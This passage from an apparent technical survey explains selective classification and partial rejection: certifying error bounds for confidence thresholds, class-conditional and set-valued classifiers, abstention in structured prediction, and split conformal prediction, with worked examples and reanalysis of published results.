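An operator usually wants the lowest threshold that meets the limit, and finding it requires testing several thresholds. Each test could pass a threshold that is too low. The simplest remedy is to divide δ by the number of tests, which keeps the total chance of such a failure to at most δ. This loosens the bound, as shown below for 10 errors in 1,000 accepted cases.

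| Thresholds tested | δ for each test | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 2.9% |

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, kept the number of tests small with a binary search. They called the algorithm selection with guaranteed risk, or SGR. With 1,000 held-out cases, it works like this:

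1. Sort the cases by confidence.
2. Use the confidence of the middle case as the threshold, and count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. Compute the binomial bound with δ/10, because halving a list of 1,000 takes ten steps.
4. If the bound is below the limit, move halfway towards the least confident case. Otherwise move halfway towards the most confident one.
5. After ten steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

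The returned bound can be above the requested limit if the confidence score is poor, so the operator has to check it.

Their best-known result was for the full ImageNet dataset, where they counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five highest-ranked. Using softmax response on a ResNet-50 network and about 25,000 held-out images, they reported a guaranteed error rate of at most 2%, with probability 99.9%, while accepting 59% of test images. When only the network's first choice counted, they could accept only 26% of images under the same 2% limit. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the method to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

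However, the published bounds are tighter than the formula allows. The reported figures for the 2% result imply about 269 errors among 14,845 accepted held-out images. With δ = 0.001 divided among 15 tests, the binomial bound is about 2.3%. For a single threshold, a bound of 2.0% would have a confidence of about 95%. The error rate on the separate test images was 1.9%, so the classifier may well have met the limit, but the data don't support the stated 99.9% confidence.

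The proof also wrongly treats each tested threshold as fixed in advance, although earlier results decide which threshold comes next. The search makes only ten tests but could end at almost any of 1,000 thresholds. Dividing δ by ten is still enough if the thresholds come from a fixed list and the selective risk never rises as the threshold goes up. In that case, failing to certify a safe threshold sends the search to stricter ones, which are also safe, so a search that has not yet certified an unsafe threshold can reach unsafe thresholds along only one path. But selective risk can rise with the threshold, for example when a network's most confident answers include some bad mistakes. The safe choice is then to divide δ by the number of thresholds in the list, which raises the bound in the example from 2.1% to 2.9%.

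### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) fixes the list of thresholds first and treats the choice among them as a multiple testing problem. The null hypothesis for each threshold is that its selective risk exceeds λ, and the p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the risk were exactly λ. For 10 errors in 1,000 accepted answers and λ = 2%, the p-value is about 0.01. This is low enough to certify the threshold at δ = 0.05 if it is the only one tested. If ten are tested, it is too high, because each p-value must then be at most 0.05/10 = 0.005.

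With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes is safe. The operator can therefore pick any of them, such as the one that accepts the most inputs, without further correction. The guarantee holds even if selective risk doesn't fall as the threshold rises.

Dividing δ equally makes each test stricter than necessary when neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases. Fixed sequence testing instead tests each threshold at the full δ, starting with the one most likely to be safe, usually the strictest, and stopping at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most δ. However, strict thresholds accept few cases and can fail for lack of data. At a limit of 2% and δ = 0.05, a threshold that accepts 148 held-out cases fails even without an error, so a sequence that starts there certifies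 no thresholds. In their ImageNet experiment, with 5,000 held-out images and a limit of 15%, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images.

Another way to avoid dividing δ is to choose the threshold on one labelled set and test it once on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves guarantees for both this method and dividing δ. The single test uses the full δ but has fewer cases, because some of the labels were used to choose the threshold.

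The framework can also control several risks at once, such as the chance that a predicted set of labels omits the true one. A threshold must then pass a separate test for each risk, which is equivalent to using the largest of its p-values.

### A poor score lowers the acceptance rate

These proofs assume nothing about the confidence score except that it was not trained on the held-out labels, so the bound is equally valid for softmax response, a learned SELE score or a random number. Comparing several scores on the same held-out set adds to the number of tests, so *ShiftGuard* counts every combination of score and threshold when it divides δ.

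The score affects how many inputs the system can accept. If a classifier errs on 5% of inputs and the score is random, the selective risk is 5% at every threshold. With a limit of 2%, the correct result is to reject everything. Zhou and Wang found a similar result on real data. At a limit of 20%, the binomial bound allowed a detector of AI-generated images to accept about 10% of its inputs. It allowed faulty-machine detectors that did little better than chance to accept almost none. A learned score can therefore raise or lower the acceptance rate, depending on its quality, but the bound holds either way.

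### Zero errors, by assumption

A binomial bound is above zero even when the held-out set contains no errors, so testing alone can't guarantee an error-free classifier. El-Yaniv and Wiener's rule for noise-free problems does guarantee one, by answering only where all the functions in a known family that fit the training data agree. The rule assumes that the true function belongs to this family and always fits the data, so a unanimous answer is certain to be right, not just right with probability 1 − δ. A single wrong training label can eliminate the true function, and the remaining functions may then agree on a wrong answer.

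The acceptance rate is the uncertain part. For a family of N functions and n training examples, it is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

1 − (N · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the rule accepts at least 93% of inputs if the family has 100 functions, and at least 30% if it has 1,000. With 10,000 functions, the formula gives no guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that the bound can't be improved much in general.

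With an infinite family, the acceptance rate can fall to zero, even if the family is as simple as all straight-line boundaries in the plane. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, one for each label, and a straight line can separate them. For each label, the region where all lines that fit the training data agree is a polygon whose corners are training points on that label's arc. Between neighbouring corners, the arc lies outside the polygon, so some line that fits all the data puts that part of the arc on the other label's side. The rule therefore rejects every new input, however large the training set.

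When the inputs come from a less contrived source, a finite mixture of Gaussian distributions, the acceptance rate of the same rule approaches 100% as the training set grows. The rule is also practical for linear boundaries. It adds each new input to the training set with each label in turn and checks whether a line can still separate the classes. If only one label passes, the rule answers with that label.

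Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) dropped the noise-free assumption in *Agnostic Selective Classification*. Their classifier aims to match the predictions of the best function in the family on accepted inputs, including its errors. They proved that, under certain conditions, the share of rejected inputs shrinks with more data. The exact method requires finding the function with the fewest training errors, which is computationally hard, so they used an approximation.

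### High error rates behind a low average

Selective risk is an average over all accepted inputs, so an upper bound on it doesn't limit the error rate in each subgroup. Suppose the 1,000 accepted cases consist of 950 healthy patients, with 2 of the 10 errors, and 50 ill patients, with the other 8. The overall bound is still 1.7%, but the classifier got 16% of the ill patients wrong, and the 95% upper bound on their error rate is about 27%.

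Zhou and Wang found such differences among image generators. At a threshold certified for an overall limit of 20%, the share of fakes among accepted images was at most 2% for two generators and 23% to 30% for two others. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that an overall guarantee has no mechanism to detect or correct a violation in a minority group. Testing each group separately provides one, but requires enough accepted cases in each group.

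### Separate limits for two classes

*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) builds a separate error limit for each class into training for problems with two labels. The method learns one region of inputs for each class. The classifier predicts a class where only that class's region applies, abstains where the two regions overlap, and assigns label 0 to inputs in neither region. Training minimizes the overlap while keeping the share of each class that falls outside its own region below that class's limit.

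That share counts all inputs of the class, including those on which the classifier abstains. If it abstains on 60 of 100 ill patients and gets 35 right and 5 wrong, the class error is 5%, but the error rate among the ill patients who got an answer is 5/40, or 12.5%. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, likewise limit the share of all inputs that end in a wrong answer, which is lower than the selective risk whenever the system rejects anything. A 5% limit on either quantity is therefore weaker than a 5% limit on the error rate among accepted answers.

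The bounds in the main theorem depend on the VC dimension d of the family of regions, which is the largest number of points that the family can split in every possible way. With n₀ training examples in class 0 and n₁ in class 1, the error on class i exceeds its limit by at most a constant times √(d · log(nᵢ)/nᵢ). The abstention rate exceeds the best possible by at most a similar amount, with the total number of examples n in place of nᵢ. Both bounds hold with high probability. Kalan and colleagues also proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee that the excess abstention shrinks faster.

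A method without randomness must allow some overshoot of the error limits, because on some problems keeping errors strictly below them forces the classifier to abstain on everything, even if it knows the distribution. Kalan and colleagues therefore add a version that occasionally replaces a learned region with the whole input space, which brings the class error to zero. If the learned region's error is at most λ + ε, keeping it with probability λ/(λ + ε) brings the average error down to at most λ. The limit then holds on average over this random choice, but not necessarily for the region in use.

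For neural networks, they replace the error counts with smooth surrogate losses, in two versions. The additive loss is easier to optimise. The other multiplies the losses of the two regions, so it penalises an input less when the input lies in only one region. They compared both with Lei's 2014 method, which thresholds estimated class probabilities. The limit was 5% for each class, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

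| Dataset | Abstention, Lei | Abstention, additive | Abstention, product | Class errors, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebral column | 35.1% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 4.7% and 5.4% |
| Gamma-ray telescope | 59.7% | 51.1% | 43.3% | 4.2% and 4.9% |
| Vowel sounds | 56.1% | 52.9% | 44.8% | 5.5% and 4.8% |
| Motor faults | 28.3% | 6.4% | 1.7% | 4.4% and 5.4% |

The product loss abstained least on all four datasets, though on three of them the error for one class was slightly above the limit. On a fifth dataset, of brain signals from one person, a linear model with the product loss abstained on 0.8% of inputs, compared with 22.9% for Lei's method. Lei's method varied so much on this dataset that it probably rejected almost everything in a few runs.

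Lei's method used nonparametric probability estimates in these comparisons, not the probabilities of a similar neural network, so the gain could come from the network rather than from learning the two regions directly. The theory also does not cover the best results, because the guarantee for the optimiser applies only to convex problems with the additive loss. Kalan and colleagues leave open how a low surrogate loss translates into a low abstention rate.

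The constants in the theorem are also unspecified, so an operator can't use it to check whether a particular classifier meets its limits. The operator can check this with a binomial test on new cases from each class. At δ = 0.05, certifying a class error of at most 5% takes at least 59 cases of that class without an error. The vertebral test sets contained about 30 healthy patients each, too few to certify the limit even if the classifier had made no mistakes on them.

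## Partial rejection: answering with a set of labels

A classifier that can't choose a single label can still give a useful answer by ruling some out, provided there are at least three labels. Karlsson and Hössjer apply their scheme, which answers with a set of labels, to four similar species of warbler. The answer {reed warbler, marsh warbler} is a partial rejection that excludes the other two species. An empty set might mean that the bird belongs to a fifth species or that somebody measured its wing wrongly.

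Such a set lists candidates for a single true label. Multi-label classification also returns sets, but several labels can be true at once, as when a Wikipedia article belongs to several categories. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Set-valued classification*, trace the difference to the training data. A multi-label example comes with a yes or no for every label, and the labels' probabilities can add up to more than 1. In set-valued classification, each example has only one label, so the posteriors sum to 1. The distinction can be less clear in practice. ImageNet gives each photograph one label even if it shows both a banana and an orange, so both names in a set may be correct although only one matches the ImageNet label.

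### The best set under a size penalty

A classifier that always returned every label would never miss the true one, so the reward has to fall as the set grows. Karlsson and Hössjer reward a set of m labels with

1[the set contains the true label] − penalty(m).

The expected reward on one input is the sum of the posteriors of the labels in the set, minus penalty(m), which depends only on the set's size m. The best set of size m therefore holds the m most probable labels. With four labels, this leaves five sets to compare, one for each size from 0 to 4, instead of 16.

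If each extra label adds at least as large a penalty as the one before, the search is simpler still. It starts with the most probable label and adds labels in decreasing order of posterior, stopping when the next label's posterior is less than the penalty it would add. All later labels would fail the same test, because their posteriors are no higher and their added penalties are no lower.

Suppose each label after the first reduces the reward by 0.2. The table gives the expected reward for inputs A, B and C from the opening section.

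| Input | 1 label | 2 labels | 3 labels | 4 labels | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.40 | {1} |
| B (0.48, 0.46, 0.04, 0.02) | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.40 | {1, 2} |
| C (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.40 | all four |

Chow's rule rejected both B and C, while this one separates them.

A drawback of this rule is that it ties the penalty for full rejection to the penalty per extra label, whereas Chow's rule sets it separately. If the penalty per extra label rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the penalty for full rejection becomes 0.9, three times as large, and no second label is worth adding on C. The classifier then switches from rejecting C fully to answering {1}, which is wrong 72% of the time. An operator can set a separate penalty for full rejection, because the comparison of all sizes works for any penalty. With 0.2 per extra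 label but a flat 0.3 for the full set, A, B and C still get one, two and four labels.

The appropriate penalty depends on what happens to the rejected inputs. Karlsson and Hössjer consider handing them to an expert. An ordinary reject option is enough if the expert charges a flat fee, but partial rejection can save money if the fee depends on how many labels remain.

They also describe a relative version, which includes every label whose posterior is at least a fraction ρ of the largest one. At ρ = 0.5 the thresholds for A, B and C are 0.45, 0.24 and 0.14, and the sets are again {1}, {1, 2} and all four. The relative rule never returns an empty set, and it singles out one of several nearly equal labels only when ρ is close to 1.

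### Groups of labels

Confusing two strains of a disease that need the same treatment matters less than confusing two diseases that need different treatments. To account for this, Karlsson and Hössjer divide the labels into groups. Each extra label from the true label's group adds a penalty of a, and each label from any other group adds a penalty of b.

Let P be the total posterior of a group. The group's most probable label joins the set if its posterior is at least

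b · (1 − P),

because including it costs b whenever the true label lies in another group. Every further label from the group needs a posterior of at least

a · P + b · (1 − P).

For input C, suppose labels 1 and 2 form one group and labels 3 and 4 form the other. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.23 in the first group and 0.27 in the second, so the answer is {1, 2}. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, only the top label of each group passes, so the answer is {1, 3}. Both labels in {1, 2} come from the same group, which is the wrong one 46% of the time, whereas {1, 3} always includes a member of the right group but contains the true label only 52% of the time.

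The cost b is easy to set the wrong way round because it applies to naming labels from a wrong group, not to leaving out the right one. A high b therefore makes the classifier name labels from fewer groups. Someone who mainly wants to avoid missing the right group needs a small b and a large a. If b is very high, the classifier names no labels, as on C with a = 0 and b = 0.7, where the answer is the empty set.

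### The warbler study

Karlsson and Hössjer tested the grouped version on 882 young birds: 409 reed warblers, 414 marsh warblers, 41 Blyth's reed warblers and 18 paddyfield warblers. The birds are a subset of the data used in *Identification of taxon through classification with partial reject options* (2019). The two common species formed one group and each rare species its own, a division Karlsson and Hössjer call quite arbitrary. The inputs were wing length, notch length and notch position, which the model assumed to follow a multivariate normal distribution within each species. Each bird was classified using data from the other 881.

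A posterior depends on how common each species is as well as on the measurements. Suppose a bird's measurements are 50 times as likely for a paddyfield warbler as for a reed warbler, but paddyfield warblers are 1,000 times rarer. The odds are still 20 to 1 in favour of the reed warbler. Karlsson and Hössjer tried three sets of assumed species frequencies. The table shows how often the answer was anything other than the correct species alone, so partial rejections count as failures.

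| Assumed species frequencies | Failures, each bird counted equally | Failures, each species counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| As in the sample | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| As in the bird observatory's records | 6.7% | 19.4% |

The first column represents 14 birds in the top two rows and 59 in the last. With a third weighting, which puts most weight on the rarest species, the failure rate rose from 4.1% under the sample's frequencies to 49.6% under the observatory's.

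These figures show how much worse a realistic prior does when an observer cares about rare birds, but they don't show that the observatory's frequencies are a bad choice in the field. The two rare species make up 6.7% of the sample, far more than in the observatory's records, so the test contains many more of the birds that those frequencies count against. The 9.1% is doubtful, because Karlsson and Hössjer describe the failure curves for equal and sample frequencies as similar, and their search for the best b may have stopped at a local minimum. All the rates are also slightly too low, since each is the lowest that any b achieved on the same birds.

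A label set can compensate for the prior by including rare species more readily. Karlsson and Hössjer also fixed *a* at half of *b* and looked for the largest *b* at which the set omitted the true species at most 5% of the time, counting each species equally. The resulting costs imply that a species alone in its group joins the set at a posterior of about 70% under equal frequencies, but at 30% under the observatory's frequencies. The study doesn't report the sizes of the sets, so it illustrates the method but doesn't measure what partial rejection gains over full rejection.

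### What each formulation holds fixed

The idea of rejecting only some labels goes back to the 1990s. Ha (1997), in *Comparison of class-selective rejection rules for OCR*, calls a rule class-selective if it rejects an ambiguous character only from the classes least likely to have produced it. Such a rule errs when it rejects the true class. In Ha's formulation, as Chzhen and colleagues present it, the classifier minimises

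miss rate + λ · average set size,

where the miss rate is the share of inputs whose set omits the true label. The solution is to include every label with a posterior of at least λ. The only difference from the penalty above is that the first label also has a price, so at λ = 0.3 input C gets the empty set instead of a bad guess. Le Capitaine (2014) later offered a unified view of such rules under the name class-selection.

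The weight λ is hard to choose because it does not directly limit the miss rate or the set size. Other formulations fix one of these and minimise the other. *Optimal Decision Rule with Class-Selective Rejection and Performance Constraints* treats all these formulations as one kind of problem, defined by a cost to minimise, a list of the label sets that the classifier may return, and constraints on its performance.

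The next table applies several rules to a population in which A, B and C are equally common. None of the rules randomises.

| Rule | A | B | C | Average size | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule, rejection cost 0.3 | {1} | all | all | 3.00 | 3.3% |
| Ha's rule, λ = 0.2 | {1} | {1, 2} | all | 2.33 | 5.3% |
| Always two labels | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | 2.00 | 19.0% |
| Average size at most 2 | {1} | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} | 2.00 | 12.7% |
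| Miss rate at most 6% on average | {1} | {1, 2} | all | 2.33 | 5.3% |
| Miss rate at most 6% on every input | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | all | 2.67 | 3.7% |

A fixed number of labels works for a screen with room for exactly two suggestions, but it gives A one more label than it needs and C too few. Limiting the average number of labels instead moves that label from A to C and cuts the miss rate by a third. On three image datasets, Chzhen and colleagues also found that limiting the average size always gave a lower miss rate than fixing the size.

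Limiting the miss rate on every input is the most demanding requirement, and nobody can check it directly because an input normally occurs once, with one label. Chzhen and colleagues used the miss rate within each class as a stand-in. Enforcing a low limit on every input required far more than ten labels on average on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but fewer than two on handwritten digits. They conclude that limiting the average miss rate may be preferable for ImageNet.

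But the average miss rate can be low even when the rate for one label is high. In the row with an average limit of 6%, the classifier never misses label 1, but it misses label 3 on A and B, which together contain 23% of the inputs whose true label is 3. To keep the miss rate for label 3 below 10%, the classifier would have to add label 3 to the set for B.

### The fewest labels for a given miss rate

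*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, by Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, deals with both kinds of limit. For an overall limit, including label y at input x adds one to the size of the set there and p(y | x) to the chance that the set contains the true label. Since every label adds the same amount to the size, the classifier should include the input-label pairs with the highest posteriors across all inputs until it reaches the required label coverage. The result is one threshold for all labels.

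When each label has its own limit, each label also gets its own threshold, set just low enough to meet that limit. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman proved that the resulting sets have the smallest average size of any that meet the limits. For every label, these sets also minimise the chance of including it when it is false.

They compared such sets with full rejection on the task of sorting 4,177 abalones, a kind of shellfish, into three age groups from measurements such as length and weight. Both methods used the same estimated probabilities and aimed for an overall label coverage of 90%. If a full rejection counts as three labels, answers averaged 2.02 labels with full rejection and 1.78 with partial rejection. An average of 2.02 means that the full-rejection classifier rejected about half of the animals. Its answers included the true label for only 78% of the middle-aged abalones, compared with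 91% for the label sets. In a version with separate limits, the sets often combined neighbouring age groups but never contained just young and old.

The gain was larger with ten handwritten digits. At a label coverage of 98%, the average set size fell from 2.09 with full rejection to 1.27 with partial rejection. The sets also showed which digits the classifier confuses. The labels 3 and 5 appeared together in the sets for 109 of the 2,007 test images, and 0 and 7 never did.

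If the estimated probabilities were exact, the set-valued classifier could not do worse than full rejection in these comparisons, because full rejection is one of its options. The experiments show the size of the gain, which matters only if someone can use a shorter list. A postal clerk who has to look at every doubtful digit anyway may save little time from knowing that it is a 3 or a 5.

### Empty sets

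When the limit on the miss rate is high, the labels whose omission adds least to the miss rate may include every label of a doubtful input, which then receives an empty set. Such a set doesn't show that the input is an outlier, which is what Karlsson and Hössjer want it to mean. Posteriors sum to 1 even for an outlier, so a threshold on them returns an empty set because several labels compete, as on C at λ = 0.3, and not because the input is strange. The digit images support this, since many of those that first received an empty set were ambiguous even to the human eye.

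Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman offer two remedies for empty sets. The simpler one answers with the single label that an ordinary classifier would give. The average set size then exceeds the smallest possible by at most the share of inputs that had empty sets. This satisfies the limits but hides the ambiguity. The other remedy lowers the labels' thresholds in small steps, each time choosing the label whose step adds least to the average set size. It stops when the thresholds add up to 1 or less, because at least one posterior must then reach its threshold.

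On the iris data, which covers 150 flowers of three species, the thresholds began at 0.999, 0.585 and 0.660 and ended at 0.376, 0.203 and 0.411. With the final thresholds, one flower received two labels and the others received one each. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman tested this classifier on the same flowers it had learned from, so the result shows how the procedure works but not how well it would do on new flowers.

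### Estimating probabilities or learning the sets directly

The usual way to build these classifiers is to estimate the posteriors and put the estimates into the optimal rule. Chzhen and colleagues point out that a rule returning a fixed number of labels then needs only the correct order of the labels on each input, whereas a rule that limits average set size also needs a threshold. Unlabelled inputs are enough to set this threshold, because the size of a set doesn't depend on the true label. A limit on the average miss rate needs labelled examples to set its threshold. In their ImageNet experiment, the threshold for average size also stabilised with fewer examples than the threshold for miss rate. Conformal prediction sets such thresholds to guarantee label coverage.

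With separate limits for each label, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman bound the share of a label's inputs on which the estimated rule and the ideal one disagree about including that label. With high probability, it is at most a constant times

ε^γ + √(log n / n),

where ε is the largest error in the estimated posteriors, n is the number of examples, and γ is larger when fewer inputs have posteriors near the threshold. An error in a posterior of 0.9 is harmless if the threshold is 0.2, but the same error at 0.21 can change the set.

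Wang and Qiao (2022), in *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection*, avoid estimating probabilities, which is difficult when inputs have many features. For each label, they learn a function f that is positive where the label belongs in the set. Training makes the region where f is positive as small as possible, subject to a limit on the share of that label's examples outside it. To make this trainable, they replace the counts of examples inside and outside the region with hinge losses. A hinge loss is never smaller than the count it replaces, so keeping the loss within the limit keeps the share of training examples outside the region below that limit. Each label is a separate problem, so the functions can be trained in parallel.

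The method measures the size of each label's region on unlabelled inputs from the population where the classifier will be used, which may include classes missing from the training data. Training shrinks a region that covers many inputs of a new class, because that region counts as large. An empty label set can therefore signal a new class, which a threshold on posteriors can't do. The method assumes that inputs of each known class have the same distribution in training and in use, although the classes may become more or less common.

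### Leaving parts of an answer blank

Some answers have many parts. To cut an animal out of a photograph, a program labels every pixel as foreground or background, and it might reasonably leave only the blurred edge blank. If an answer has k parts with two options each, there are 2ᵏ complete answers. Leaving j parts blank amounts to returning the set of 2ʲ complete answers that match the parts the program filled in. This is partial rejection with each complete answer treated as a label, so the number of labels is very large, and the program can return only some of the possible sets.

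*Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Nueve, 2025) studies the Lovász hinge, a surrogate loss that researchers often use for such problems. The target loss is a function F of the set of wrong parts. F never falls as errors accumulate, and it is submodular, meaning that an error adds no more to F when there are already others than it would alone. An example is the Jaccard loss for images, which divides the number of wrong pixels by the number that are wrong or truly foreground.

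The Lovász hinge works as follows:

1. Give each part i a score uᵢ, and compute its shortfall max(0, 1 − uᵢyᵢ), where yᵢ is the correct label, −1 or +1.
2. Sort the parts from the largest shortfall to the smallest.
3. Add the parts in that order to a set that starts empty, and note how much each one raises F.
4. Multiply each shortfall by that amount and sum the results.

The loss is convex, so it is easy to minimise. People have used it to choose complete answers by taking the sign of each score. Finocchiaro and colleagues proved that this is inconsistent unless F adds up a fixed penalty for each wrong part. Where F is the same for every correct answer, no other way of turning scores into complete answers removes the inconsistency. For the Jaccard loss, which depends on the correct answer, they proved that the sign rule is inconsistent when there are three or more parts.

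For example, let the four labels of input C stand for the four complete answers to a problem with two parts, and let F be 1 if either part is wrong and 0 otherwise. The best complete answer is label 1, with a posterior of 0.28. But scores of +1 or −1 that encode this answer have an expected hinge loss of 2 · 0.72 = 1.44, while two scores of 0 have a loss of 1. Training therefore leads to scores of 0 whichever label has the posterior of 0.28, so the best answer can't be identified from the scores.

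The Lovász hinge is consistent for a different target, in which the system may leave any parts blank:

F(wrong parts) + F(wrong or blank parts).

A wrong part counts in both terms, while a blank part counts only in the second. Suppose an answer has three parts, one certain and two as random as coin tosses, and F is the square root of the number of errors. Guessing both uncertain parts gives an average loss of 1.71, and leaving both blank gives a loss of 1.41. If F just counted errors, both choices would give an average loss of 2. Blanks would then never be better than guesses, which is why the sign rule works in that case. Leaving only one part blank never helps, whatever F is, provided that F doesn't depend on the correct answer. The expected loss with one blank is the average of the expected losses from the two ways of filling it in, so at least one of those is as good as the blank.

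To turn the scores into an answer, Finocchiaro and colleagues sort them by absolute size, look for sufficiently wide gaps between neighbours, and cut at the gap closest to a chosen level τ. Parts whose scores fall below the cut in absolute size stay blank. They proved that this rule is consistent for every F of the kind described, under the usual assumption that training reaches the minimum over all functions. The more obvious rule, leaving a part blank when its score is within a fixed distance of 0, isn't consistent in general.

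They tested the method with the Jaccard loss on photographs of 65,536 pixels each. At τ = 0 the network left almost nothing blank and labelled 87.9% of pixels correctly. At τ = 1 it left 5.6% blank and labelled 89.9% of the rest correctly. These figures imply that about 45% of the blank pixels would have been wrong, compared with 12% of all pixels, so the network mostly left pixels blank where its labels were almost as likely to be wrong as right. Even the highest setting leaves few pixels blank, and an operator can't leave more blank by lowering a rejection cost, because the target has no adjustable one. For instance, when F is 1 for any error, the target is Chow's rule for the whole answer with c fixed at 0.5. They also didn't compare the method with a plain threshold on each pixel's estimated probability.

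So far, the method extends only partly to more than two classes per pixel. One approach gives each class its own yes-or-no label at each pixel. The Lovász hinge is then consistent for the multi-class Jaccard loss with blanks, but the output can assign two classes to the same pixel or leave only some of its labels blank. The other approach writes each class as a short binary code. For certain losses, leaving a pixel's whole code blank is at least as good as leaving only some of it blank, so each pixel gets either one class or none. The multi-class Jaccard loss is not one of these, and it is an open question whether the Lovász hinge is consistent for a sensible version of that loss with abstention.

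## Guaranteeing that the set contains the true label

If a classifier returns every label with an estimated probability above 0.2, nobody knows in advance how often its sets will omit the true label. When the estimates are overconfident, a rule meant to omit it on 10% of inputs may omit it on 20%. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and their collaborators developed from the late 1990s, sets the threshold using held-out cases, so it doesn't need the estimates to be accurate. The sets then contain the true label with at least the chosen probability, for any classifier and any distribution, as long as the held-out cases and the new input are exchangeable.

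### Split conformal prediction

The version in common use, split conformal prediction, keeps the held-out cases apart from the training data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes it in steps like these:

1. Train a classifier and use it to define a score s(x, y) that is high when label y looks wrong for input x. A common choice is 1 minus the estimated probability of y.
2. Compute the score of each of the n held-out cases with its correct label.
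3. Choose an error level α, and let k be (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The cut-off is the kth smallest of the n scores.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most the cut-off.

With 99 held-out cases and an error level of 10%, k is 0.9 · 100 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.75. The classifier then returns every label with an estimated probability of at least 0.25. If its estimates for inputs A, B and C from the opening section are correct, the sets are {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2}.

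The proof starts by adding the new input, with its unknown true label, to the 99 held-out cases, which gives 100 scores. Because the order of the data carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, assuming no ties. The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, meaning its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of that is 90/100.

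In general the label coverage is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise it. The denominator is n + 1 because it counts the new input as well as the n held-out cases. With 100 held-out cases and a 10% level, taking the 90th smallest score would give a label coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, so the method takes the 91st. If k is larger than n, there is no kth smallest score and the classifier has to return every label. This happens with fewer than nine held-out cases at a 10% level, and with fewer than 19 at a 5% level.

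The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the classifier. Even a useless one gets 90% coverage, but with large sets. However, the score has to be fixed before anyone uses the held-out labels. Even picking the better of two finished models by their error on the held-out set removes the guarantee.

Holding out data leaves less for training. Full conformal prediction avoids this by adding the new input to the training set with each candidate label in turn and retraining every time. With 1,000 labels, this takes 1,000 training runs for each new input, so the split version is far more common.

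### Four kinds of label coverage

"90% label coverage" can refer to four guarantees of very different strength.

| The 90% holds | Possible for every distribution? | What it takes with 99 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| on average over inputs and held-out sets | yes | the 90th smallest score as cut-off |
| for the held-out set in use, with 95% confidence | yes, if cases are independent | the 95th smallest score as cut-off |
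| within each class | yes | a cut-off per label, from at least nine cases of that label |
| for each individual input | only with almost all labels in every set | no useful method exists |

The guarantee proved above is an average over draws of the held-out set, but an operator collects one held-out set and keeps using it. For independent cases without ties, the label coverage from one held-out set follows a Beta distribution. With 99 cases and a 10% level, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is 3 percentage points. About 46% of held-out sets give a label coverage below 90%, and one in twenty gives less than 84.6%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls below one percentage point.

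To protect against an unlucky held-out set, Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, uses a binomial calculation much like the one that bounds selective risk. If the cut-off is the 95th smallest of 99 scores, four held-out cases lie above it. The chance that coverage of the true label is below 90% then equals the chance of at most four misses in 99 tries with a miss probability of 10%, which is 2.5%. For the 94th smallest score it is 6.1%, which is too high for 95% confidence. The stricter cut-off raises the average coverage to 95%, but it also adds labels to the sets. Fewer extra labels are needed with more data, so with 999 cases a cut-off at about the 915th smallest score is enough.

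Full conformal prediction does not guarantee coverage conditional on the training set. When inputs are continuous, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* constructs a score for which label coverage is zero for nearly a fraction α of training sets. The score is contrived, so the example shows a limit on what can be proved more than a problem to expect in ordinary use.

### Coverage within classes and groups

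An average over all inputs can hide poor coverage of a rare class. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* gives an example with one measurement and two classes, where class 1 makes up 95% of the inputs. The measurement is normally distributed in both classes with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is −1 in class 1 and 1 in class 2. With exact posteriors, the smallest sets that reach an overall coverage of 96% contain the true label for 99% of class 1 but only 32% of class 2.

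The remedy is to compute a separate cut-off for each label, using only the held-out cases with that label. The ranking argument then applies within each label. A label with too few held-out cases has no cut-off, so it goes into every set. With hundreds of rare labels, the sets could become very large.

Vovk tried both versions on 4,601 messages, some of them spam. He trained boosted decision trees on 2,602 messages, used another 999 to set the cut-offs, and tested on the remaining 1,000. The table gives averages over eight random splits at an error level of 5%.

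| Cut-off | Misses, all messages | Misses, legitimate email | Misses, spam | Sets with both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all | 5.75% | 3.64% | 9.06% | 0.41% |
| One per class | 5.11% | 5.10% | 5.15% | 1.15% |

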